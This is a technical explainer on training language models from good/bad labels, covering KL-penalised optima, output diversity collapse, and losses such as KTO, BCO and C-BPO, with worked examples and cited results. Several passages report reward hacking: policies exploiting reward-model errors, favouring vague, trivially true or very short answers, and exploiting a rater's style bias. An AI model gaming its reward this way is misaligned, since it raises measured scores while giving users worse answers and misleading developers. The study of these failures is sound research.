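Partial credit also breaks ties, since a program that passes seven of ten tests can earn 0.7 instead of 0. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide, recommends supervised fine-tuning first and then partial credit if the reward stays at zero. But once a model sometimes succeeds, the benefit may not last. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trained models with RLOO on both kinds of reward. With the 0/1 reward, the models solved 41.0% of problems on the first attempt and 58.8% within 16 attempts, compared with 40.8% and 57.1% with partial credit.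 Under GRPO, partial credit sped up early training but brought no lasting gain.

A pairwise reward model almost never gives every answer in a group the same score, so almost every group provides a direction for updating the policy. If all the answers are bad, this may help the policy eventually reach a good one. If all are equally good, the differences in score are meaningless, and GRPO magnifies them when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 produce advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

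The problem gets worse when one label covers a long task. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task of H steps in which the label is good with probability σ(total reward). When the total is far from zero, nearly all the labels are the same. The paper proves that the reward lost during learning can grow with the factor exp(H·r/2m), where r is the largest possible reward per step and m is the number of equal segments with separate labels. If H·r = 10, the factor is 148 with one label for the whole task and 2.7 with five labels. Splitting the task makes little difference when the feedback is a numerical total instead of a label. These results assume that rewards are a linear function of known features, a far simpler setting than a language model.

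### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a 0/1 reward, the factor by which the best policy multiplies an output's reference probability, exp(R/β), is e^(1/β) for every good output and 1 for every bad one. Let A be the reference model's good rate. Before rescaling, the good outputs have a total weight of A·e^(1/β) and the bad ones 1 − A, so

final good rate = A·e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β))

The penalty therefore multiplies the odds of a good output by e^(1/β). Raising the rate of good outputs from 0.1 to 0.9 means raising the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This requires 1/β = log 81 = 4.39, or a β of about 0.23. Starting from 0.5, a β of about 0.46 is enough to reach 0.9.

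In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) therefore suggests that developers choose a target good rate and calculate β from it, since the same β has very different effects on weak and strong models. Its effect also varies by prompt. With β = 0.23, a prompt that starts at a good rate of 1% reaches only about 45%, while one that starts at 50% reaches 99%. If the reference model never gives a good answer, the formula leaves the good rate at zero.

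GRPO's division also changes this optimum by widening the gap between the rewards for good and bad outputs from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a good rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. The same β therefore restrains the policy most on prompts where it succeeds half the time, and least where it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated GRPO updates with a KL penalty still settle at a higher good rate than the reference model's if each update is solved exactly.

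A developer with a classifier can use one of three values as the reward: the classifier's probability P(good), the logarithm of that probability, or a label that is 1 when P(good) exceeds a threshold. The table shows how much each reward multiplies the odds of an output with P(good) = 0.9 relative to one with P(good) = 0.6.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(good) | 1.35 | 20 |
| log P(good) | 1.5 | 58 |
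| Label with threshold 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Label with threshold 0.7 | 2.7 | 22,026 |

A threshold gives the difference between two values either no weight or the maximum weight. The logarithm depends on ratios, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a bigger improvement than one from 0.6 to 0.9.

When the reward is log P(good) and β = 1, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · P(good). By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the reference model's outputs that raters would call good. Single labels from random raters can't replace the classifier, because training on them directly maximizes P(good) rather than its logarithm, and taking the logarithm of each label fails because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

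### Why good outputs can become alike

With a 0/1 reward, a policy that gives many different good answers and one that repeats a single good answer both earn 1 every time. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective favors variety, but the reward does permit it. With pairwise scores and no penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest score.

The KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on the output being good. For any policy π that gives only good outputs,

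KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ filtered model) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for all such policies, so the filtered model has the smallest penalty. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model. The filtered model keeps the reference model's proportions among good outputs, so if one good answer was twice as likely as another, it still is.

Real models may be unable to represent the filtered model. Suppose the reference model gives three good answers with probabilities 30%, 15% and 5%, and bad answers the other half of the time. The table compares three policies on the objective, which is the good rate minus β times the KL divergence.

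| Policy | Good rate | KL | Objective, β = 0.2 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Most likely good answer only | 100% | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Reference proportions, but 90% good | 90% | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The filtered model is best at both values of β. If training can't reach it, the varied policy is better than the repetitive one at a β of 0.2 and worse at a β of 0.1. Lowering β is supposed to bring the policy closer to the filtered model, but here it leads to a repetitive policy. Dymetman argues that language models are prone to this because repeating one sequence is easy to learn, while matching the proportions of all good sequences is hard.

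Dymetman tested the argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is good if its first and last tokens are the same, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model produced a good sequence about 35% of the time. The policy's last token could depend only on the middle one, so the policy could not represent the filtered model.

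| β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The policy's limits explain why it lost most of the nine good sequences, but not why it kept only one. A policy that gives 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions also produces only good sequences, and its KL penalty is smaller than that of a policy that gives only 000. Its objective is therefore higher at β = 0.1 and below, but gradient ascent didn't find this policy. Dymetman saw a similar failure with a policy that could represent the filtered model. Starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the collapse, so lowering β gradually may help.

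For large models, researchers often measure variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A model that solves every problem 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@32 of 99.9%. A model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70% on both. Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning on 0/1 rewards raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the starting model's.

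The choice of algorithm can affect how varied a model's outputs remain after training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) compared PPO and GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. Outputs lost randomness faster under PPO. Models trained with PPO were more likely than those trained with GRPO to solve a problem in all 32 attempts, but less likely to solve it in at least one. The PPO results come from a single run for each model.

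Post-training more generally, not just with 0/1 rewards, can also reduce variety. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through post-training, including demonstrations and RLHF. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Giving a pretrained model a short opening in the style of a post-trained one also reduced its branching factor, which suggests that part of the effect comes from a few stylistic words at the beginning.

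One proposed remedy is to reverse the divergence and minimize KL(filtered model ‖ π). This amounts to sampling from the reference model, keeping the good outputs and fine-tuning on them. It heavily penalizes a policy for giving very low probability to any good output that the reference model would produce. The drawback is that it can require many samples, about 100 for each output kept if 1% are good.

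Reversing the divergence can also reduce accuracy. In the three-token experiment, the policy that minimized the reversed divergence produced varied outputs, but only 39% of them were good, barely more than for the reference model. Other divergences lie between the two extremes. Dymetman, who co-wrote a study with Kruszewski and colleagues, reports that it found a trade-off along this range, with more variety closer to the reversed divergence. *The Choice of Divergence*, which Dymetman also cites, reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@k.

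### Gaming the reward

Reward models make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, so the measured reward keeps rising while the quality of the outputs falls. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. A pairwise reward model is vulnerable because its scores have no upper limit. Suppose the reference model produces a nonsensical output once in a million samples, and the reward model scores it 5 points above ordinary answers. With β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of that output by e^25, or about 72 billion, and produces almost nothing else.

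With a 0/1 reward, an output wrongly labeled good can't score higher than a real success. Suppose 10% of the reference model's outputs are labeled good, and one in a million is nonsense wrongly labeled good. The best policy produces that nonsense at most ten times as often, or once in 100,000 outputs. The share of mistakes among outputs labeled good stays the same as in the reference model.

This protection applies only to the exact optimum. A policy that collapses onto a few outputs can collapse onto one that was wrongly labeled good, since that output earns the same reward as a real success. Mroueh notes that earlier work found reward hacking with automatic formatting checks when the KL penalty was weak.

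*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared a 0/1 reward for factual accuracy with a graded one. For the 0/1 reward, software retrieved passages from web pages related to the prompt, and a language model checked the whole answer against them. The reward was 0 if the model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The graded reward, VeriScore, split the answer into separate claims and measured the share that the web pages supported. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on each reward. They also used VeriScore to choose better and worse answers for DPO.

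| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers (%) | Incorrect short answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, 0/1 reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers. The two GRPO runs reduced errors in long answers by similar amounts, but training on VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, compared with only 0.8 for the 0/1 reward. The model trained on VeriScore had learned to make vague, trivially true statements. DPO may have improved less because its dataset was fixed, while both GRPO runs kept learning from new answers.

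The model trained on the 0/1 reward also wrote less. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, "I don't know" earned the good reward because it contradicts nothing. The model gave this reply to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. The large advantage on short answers may therefore come more from rewarding "I don't know" than from having only two reward values.

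Further tests help separate the effect of the 0/1 format from that of the checking method. When the same language model rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a 0 or 1, the policy learned to exploit the rater's bias toward certain styles, which supports the coarser reward. But turning VeriScore into a 0/1 reward with a threshold of 0.5 also lowered general quality, so the 0/1 format alone is not enough. That threshold was lenient, since an answer could pass with nearly half its claims unsupported. None of these rewards came from a pairwise reward model, so the experiment compares 0/1 rewards with graded ones, not with pairwise preferences.

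A reward that requires every claim to be correct favors short answers. If each claim is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims is entirely correct 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. When Chen and colleagues set the KL penalty β to 0.001, the model got high rewards with very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval results fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with Qwen3-8B used β = 0.001 without such a loss, but they stopped training whenever a score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

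## Losses that learn from the labels without a reward model

Reinforcement learning needs new outputs, and a label for each, at every step. Many developers have only a fixed file of prompts, outputs and labels, such as a month of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They can train the policy directly on that file, much as DPO trains on a file of comparisons.

### Imitating the good outputs

The simplest method is to discard the bad outputs and fine-tune on the good ones by next-token prediction. If the outputs came from the reference model, the policy that best fits unlimited good outputs is the filtered model, so in principle the bad ones are unnecessary. If the outputs came from people or another model, the policy also learns that source's patterns, including those unrelated to the label.

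With limited data, bad outputs help the model learn what separates them from good ones. A model trained only on the good answers "Six minutes in boiling water" and "About six minutes" may learn that a good answer names a number of minutes, which "Twenty minutes" also does. Imitation also favors the more approved answer only weakly when raters disagree. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and 90% of raters approve of one and 60% of the other. The first answer then appears 1.5 times as often among the good outputs, so the policy learns to produce it only 1.5 times as often.

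In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on only the correct solutions to math problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 30.4%, while GRPO raised the same starting model to 38.4%. GRPO also learns from incorrect solutions, but it keeps sampling new solutions during training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using the incorrect ones.

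### Conditioning on "good"

Developers can keep the bad outputs by training on all outputs, each with a "good" or "bad" marker in front. When the model is in use, the software supplies the "good" marker. A perfectly trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · P(good), which is the same target as before. The drawback is that this method has no adjustable parameter like β, so the strength of the effect is fixed.

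Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this method never did better than DPO and was significantly worse in models of 13 billion parameters or more. Luo and colleagues replaced the marker with a sentence or two of feedback on each solution, written by GPT-5-nano. Their model averaged 28.8% on the math benchmarks, slightly less than a model trained to imitate correct solutions. The starting model scored 63.8% on MATH500, one of these benchmarks. The trained model scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism, so it had learned to do worse on request much more than it had learned to do better.

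Repeating the procedure strengthens its effect. Luo and colleagues had the model answer with praise in the prompt, collected new feedback on those answers and trained on them, which raised the average to 38.7%, level with GRPO. If each round fits the data perfectly and uses the same praise, it multiplies the probabilities by P(good) again. After ten rounds, the preference for the answer with 90% approval grows from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, the same as in reinforcement learning with log P(good) as the reward and β = 0.1. But each round needs new outputs and new feedback, which a developer with only a fixed dataset doesn't have.

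### Pushing down the bad outputs

The obvious way to train on a bad output is to reverse the sign of the fine-tuning loss, so that training lowers the output's log-probability. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this ruins a model. When training raises a token's probability π, the gradient on the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) has size 1 − π, which shrinks as π approaches 1. When training lowers the probability, the gradient has the same size, so it grows as π falls. The loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing the probability down indefinitely.

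A bad label also doesn't show which part of the output was bad. Mao and colleagues give the example of two solutions that begin "First 3 + 5 = 8" and "First 3 + 5 = 7". Only the last token differs, but lowering the probability of the second solution also lowers the probability of the correct tokens before it. If the dataset also contains the first solution, raising its probability roughly cancels the effect on the shared tokens, but a dataset with unpaired labels may not contain it.

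Any usable loss therefore has to weaken its push on a bad token as the token's probability π approaches zero. Unlikelihood training (2019) minimizes −log(1 − π) for each token of a bad output, so the push equals π. Mao and colleagues propose bidirectional negative feedback (BNF), in which the push on a bad token is strongest when its probability equals the reference model's, π₀. Below that point the push is π(1 − π₀)/π₀, so it shrinks in proportion to π. The table compares the three losses for a token with π₀ = 0.20, leaving out BNF's division by output length.

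| Token's current probability | Reversed fine-tuning | Unlikelihood | BNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

BNF treats the tokens of good outputs the same way, but in the opposite direction. It has no β or class weights to tune, and Mao and colleagues report results on chat benchmarks similar to DPO's. However, BNF does little to raise a good token's probability if other examples have already pushed it far below its starting value.

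Clipping is a cruder way to limit how far training moves the model from the reference. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran PPO on a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for every good output and −1 for every bad one. Training stopped raising the probability of a token in a good output once it reached four times its probability under the reference model, and stopped lowering that of a token in a bad output once it fell to a quarter. This roughly matched DPO for all but the largest model, but it was unstable and sensitive to its settings, and they designed KTO to do better.

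### The KTO loss

KTO puts the brake on the whole output instead of on each token. It starts from the implicit reward, here without the factor β:

r = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

A positive r means that training has made the output more likely. Because there is no second output to compare, KTO compares r with a reference point, z₀, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This divergence is the average implicit reward of the policy's own outputs, so r − z₀ measures how much more training has favored this output than the policy's typical output.

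The next step turns the difference into a value between 0 and λ:

value of a good output = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))
value of a bad output = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

The weights λ_D and λ_U (for "desirable" and "undesirable") are both 1 by default. The loss is the weight minus the value, averaged over all labeled outputs. The table shows the calculation for one good and one bad output with β = 0.1, z₀ = 5 and the default weights.

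| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −80 | −70 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −65 | −60 |
| Implicit reward r | 15 | 10 |
| β(r − z₀) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Value | σ(1.0) = 0.73 | σ(−0.5) = 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The bad output has the higher loss because training has made it more likely than the policy's typical output. Gradient descent raises the log-probability of the good output and lowers that of the bad one, with a force of

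λ · β · σ(β(r − z₀)) · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

This comes to 0.020 for the good output and 0.024 for the bad one. The maximum is 0.025, when r = z₀. Because these values are small, KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of about 8 billion parameters, compared with DPO's default of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The reference point, z₀, is meant to discourage crude solutions. Suppose the policy raises r for the good output from 15 to 25 by favoring every answer of the same length. If z₀ also rises by 10, the loss stays at 0.27. But the software treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient has no term for lowering z₀. A higher z₀ only changes the size of each output's gradient.

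Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the next example's output. If one prompt asks how to boil an egg and the next asks for the capital of France, KTO computes the implicit reward of "Paris" as an answer to the egg question. It averages these rewards over the batch and replaces a negative average with zero. Using each prompt's own output would take less computation, but people often selected those outputs for being very good or very bad, so their implicit rewards are unusually large.

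Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of z₀ is biased, and the bias may be large. Implicit rewards average to the KL divergence only over the policy's own outputs. Over the reference model's outputs, they average to zero or less. The estimate averages over answers to unrelated questions, which come from neither distribution, so it need not be close to z₀. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the same good outputs, the estimate soon approaches zero, and they can set z₀ to 0.

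KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gambles. People judge outcomes relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from it, and typically weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO keeps the reference point and the S-shaped curve, but replaces the original power function with the logistic function σ, which is numerically more stable. Its default weights do not weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly value text differently from money. The form of the loss comes from prospect theory, but the evidence for using it comes from experiments.

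### Removing parts of KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose comparisons they split into good and bad outputs. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
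| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| No σ at all | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Removing σ hurt performance far more. Without it, the loss pushes every good output up and every bad output down with constant force, which is the runaway loss that Mao and colleagues describe. With log σ, the loss still pushes only weakly on outputs that the policy already treats correctly, but it pushes hardest on those the policy treats most wrongly.

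The results don't show precisely how much the reference point contributes. Raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points, twice as much as removing z₀ did, so moderate differences on this benchmark may come from how the other settings were tuned. The choice of benchmark also matters. On TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, standard KTO lowered the score from 36.3 to 31.2, while the log σ version reached 36.6.

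Another test used KTO to train a model on good outputs alone. The average over six benchmarks was 31.1 with β = 0.1 and 29.6 with β = 0.01, compared with 29.7 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same outputs. The gain at β = 0.1 came almost entirely from GSM8K. So without bad outputs, KTO mostly imitates the good ones, as fine-tuning does, but with a more complicated loss.

### Weights for good and bad labels

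Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are rarely equal in number. If n_D outputs are good and n_U are bad, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5

With one good output for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, the rule puts λ_D between 10 and 15. It comes from experiments in which a ratio of 4/3 worked best on a mixture of three datasets and a ratio of 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. The paper suggests that a ratio below 1 may work better for goals such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones.

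The weights do more than balance the totals. Suppose raters disagree about an output and a fraction p of them call it good. Writing s for σ(β(r − z₀)), the average loss is

p · λ_D · (1 − s) + (1 − p) · λ_U · s

This falls as s rises if p · λ_D is greater than (1 − p) · λ_U. KTO therefore raises the output's probability when

p > λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U)

and lowers it otherwise. With equal weights, the dividing line is 50%. If the weights follow the rule with a ratio of exactly 1, the dividing line equals the overall share of good labels in the file. When 90% of all labels are good, training lowers the probability of an answer that 80% of users like. With a ratio of 1.5, the line drops to 86%, and that answer still falls below it.

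This resembles the baseline in REINFORCE, which also compares each output with an average, but the average here covers the whole dataset instead of one prompt. Nearly every answer to an easy prompt is above the average, and nearly every answer to a hard prompt is below it. Lowering the probability of every labeled answer to a hard prompt shifts probability to answers that nobody has judged.

### Mislabeled examples and hard ones

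Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO copes well with wrong labels because its force vanishes when an output's implicit reward is extreme. The next table shows this for an output labeled good. The last column gives the force under cross-entropy, the loss in the log σ version. Both force columns omit the factor λβ.

| β(r − z₀) | Force under KTO | Force under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
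| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Among outputs labeled good, both losses nearly ignore those that the policy already strongly favors. They differ on those that training has made much less likely, which KTO skips and cross-entropy gives the most weight. Skipping them helps when the label is wrong, but a good answer that is unlike the other good outputs can also become less likely during training, and KTO then skips it too. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underfitting and suggest lowering β and training for longer.

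The protection also takes time. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so r and z₀ are zero for every output and KTO pushes on mislabeled outputs as hard as on any others. A wrong label loses its influence only after correct labels have trained the policy against outputs of that kind. With β = 0.1, a value of −5 in the table means r is 50 below z₀. If errors follow a pattern, such as raters approving long and confident wrong answers, the policy learns the pattern, and KTO skips the occasional correct label on such an answer.

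The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Ethayarajh and colleagues reason that because public datasets contain many errors and contradictions, KTO's success on them is a sign of robustness. Flipping a known share of the labels and comparing the losses would test this directly.

KTO also handles split votes differently from cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, an output with 60% approval settles at a logit of 0.41 and one with 95% approval at 2.94. KTO's average loss has no such settling point. With equal weights on good and bad labels, it keeps pushing both outputs up, though less strongly for the first (the push scales with 2p − 1, where p is the approval rate, which gives 0.2 against 0.9), so with enough training it treats an output with 60% approval as simply good.

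### Contradictory votes

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to favor KTO over DPO when people contradict one another. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of the raters prefer A. DPO's best policy then satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π₀(A)/π₀(B)

If the vote is 60 to 40 and β = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model produces B more than 58 times as often as A, DPO's best policy still produces B more often, even though most raters prefer A. A KTO update with equal weights always increases the odds of A.

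The theorem compares where DPO ends with the direction in which KTO moves, but DPO moves in the same direction as KTO. If the reference model favors B by 100 to 1, training with DPO raises A's share from 1% to 37%. It stops there because a 60–40 vote implies a reward difference of only log 1.5, or 0.41, and the KL penalty for moving further from the reference model would outweigh the gain in reward. The penalty is meant to limit movement in this way, and a developer who wants the model to favor A can lower β to 0.05, which brings A's share to 97%.

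KTO has no such stopping point. In the two-answer case, its loss keeps falling until A has all the probability, even if the vote is 51 to 49. In practice, the shrinking gradient and the end of training limit how far the policy moves, but neither limit depends on the strength of the vote.

Which behavior is better depends on why the raters disagree. If A is correct and 40% of them made a mistake, DPO learns only a weak preference for an answer that is certainly right, so it is better to follow the majority, as KTO does. Following the majority is also better if the reference model favors B for a poor reason, such as a raw pretrained model's tendency to ramble. But if 40% of people really want B, KTO pushes the model towards never producing it. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves warn that resolving contradictions in favor of the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

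### BCO: the policy as a classifier

Binary classifier optimization, or BCO, reaches a similar loss without the psychology. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a simple inequality. For any two numbers a and b,

1/(σ(a)σ(b)) = (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)

The first two terms on the right add up to 1/σ(a + b), and the other two are positive. Therefore σ(a)σ(b) is always smaller than σ(a + b). Now let r be the implicit reward including the factor β, and set a = r(good) and b = −r(bad). Taking negative logarithms gives

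−log σ(r(good) − r(bad)) < −log σ(r(good)) − log σ(−r(bad))

The left side is the DPO loss for a pair. The right side is the cross-entropy of a classifier whose logit is the implicit reward, with one term for each output. Training the policy as a good-or-bad classifier therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Each term depends on only one output, so the two outputs don't have to have the same prompt.

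The cross-entropy upper bound on the DPO loss can be far too high, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, while cross-entropy also depends on their level. BCO corrects for this by subtracting a number δ, called the reward shift, from every implicit reward.

| Reward of good output | Reward of bad output | Shift δ | DPO loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
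| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

Jung and colleagues prove that the upper bound for a pair is lowest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. With unpaired data, BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average rewards of all good and all bad outputs, which it tracks with a moving average. δ has the same role as KTO's z₀, but it can be negative and doesn't require mismatched prompts and outputs.

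BCO's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the DPO loss, so a low cross-entropy guarantees a low DPO loss. When raters disagree, the cross-entropy can't become very small and the bound doesn't guarantee a low DPO loss, so it can't explain by itself why BCO works. Using a single shift δ is also only an approximation, because the β log Z(x) term from DPO's derivation doesn't cancel here. If the log-odds of a good label are the reward, the correct shift for each prompt is −β log Z(x), which is lower for easy prompts than for hard ones. BCO's δ and KTO's batch estimate both replace these per-prompt shifts with one shared value.

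The log σ version in the KTO ablation is the same classifier with z₀ in place of δ, and it scored 11 points lower than KTO on GSM8K. Jung and colleagues found the opposite order on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The classifier with the shift did about as well as DPO, while KTO improved the model about half as much. However, they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, a fifth of what KTO's developers recommend for models of about 8 billion parameters. Neither study settles which of the two curves is better.

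### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

The inequality assumes that the good and bad outputs answer the same mix of prompts, which isn't true of real clicks. If a model writes well and codes poorly, most thumbs-up labels come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down from coding prompts. The policy can then take the same shortcut as a reward model that predicts the label from the prompt alone, favoring whatever looks like writing without learning which code is bad.

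BCO's remedy is to weight each bad output by how typical its prompt is of the good ones:

weight = P(good | prompt)/P(bad | prompt)

Jung and colleagues estimate these probabilities with a small classifier that takes only the prompt as input. Suppose the file contains 100 good and 100 bad outputs.

| Prompt type | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Weight of each bad output | Total weight of bad outputs |
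|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Coding | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |

After weighting, good and bad outputs balance within each type of prompt, so recognizing the type no longer helps. But coding now has only a fifth of the total influence, although it supplied half the labels and is where the model most needs to improve. Weighting the good outputs to match the bad ones would instead give coding four fifths. When Jung and colleagues tried this, it was the best method on one of three datasets but worse than no weighting on another.

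A test of the weights took good outputs from one collection of tasks and bad outputs from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both. When only a quarter had both, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse than its starting point on the tasks that supplied the bad outputs, while weighted BCO still improved it.

In a more realistic test, they labeled GPT-3.5's answers good if their helpfulness score was 5 and bad otherwise, then trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3.5's.

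| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 12.2% |
| With the shift | 13.8% |
| With the prompt weights | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

The gains are modest and depend on good estimates of the weights. With a single prompt classifier instead of an average of eight, the full method reached only 14.6%. If a prompt has a 99% chance of a good label, its rare bad outputs get a weight of 99, so a small error in that probability changes the weight a lot. Later papers may also use "BCO" to mean the method without the weights. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* describes it that way, and the abstract of the conference version, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), mentions only the shift.

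### "Bad" examples that contain much that is good

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* deals with a different flaw in the data. It aims to make a model write like one particular user, using the user's own texts as good examples and other people's texts as bad ones. But nobody has judged those other texts, and most of what they contain, such as correct grammar and a sensible structure for a review, is also desirable to this user. A loss that treats all of them as bad teaches the model to avoid these desirable features.

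The paper's method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be either. Suppose a fraction α of the other users' texts is in fact good. Let B be the average loss from labeling all the other users' texts bad, and let G be the average loss from labeling the target user's own texts bad. If the good texts in the mixture resemble the target user's, then

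B = α · G + (1 − α) · (loss on the truly bad texts)

Solving for the last term gives (B − αG)/(1 − α). With α = 0.4, B = 0.8 and G = 1.1, the loss on the truly bad texts is 0.6. C-BPO adds this estimate to the usual loss for the good examples. Subtracting αG gives the user's own texts an extra push upward, which offsets the unwanted downward push on features they share with other people's texts.

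The estimate can become negative when a large network memorizes the user's texts, because G then becomes very large. At G = 2.5 the estimate would be −0.33, but an average of positive losses can't be negative. C-BPO replaces negative estimates with zero. It also keeps separate moving averages of the implicit reward for the two groups, so that the shift δ doesn't drift when other users' texts greatly outnumber the target user's.

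The developer has to supply α. The paper estimates it by training a classifier to distinguish the user's texts from other people's. If the classifier's average score is 0.8 on held-out texts by the user and 0.2 on other people's texts, α is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

The researchers tested C-BPO with Mistral-7B on five writing tasks, such as product reviews and headlines. The table shows the average ROUGE-1 score across these tasks. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

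| Training | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Starting model, tuned on the tasks but not the user | 0.323 |
| Imitation of the user's texts | 0.338 |
| KTO | 0.324 |
| BCO | 0.333 |
| C-BPO | 0.359 |

KTO and BCO did worse than imitating only the target user's texts, so adding other users' texts as bad examples without correction made the results worse. KTO's poor result may again be partly due to its learning rate of 10⁻⁶. BCO is a fairer comparison because C-BPO uses the same kind of loss. When the bad examples came from the users whose writing most resembled the target user's, KTO and BCO got even worse, while C-BPO still helped but needed a larger α.

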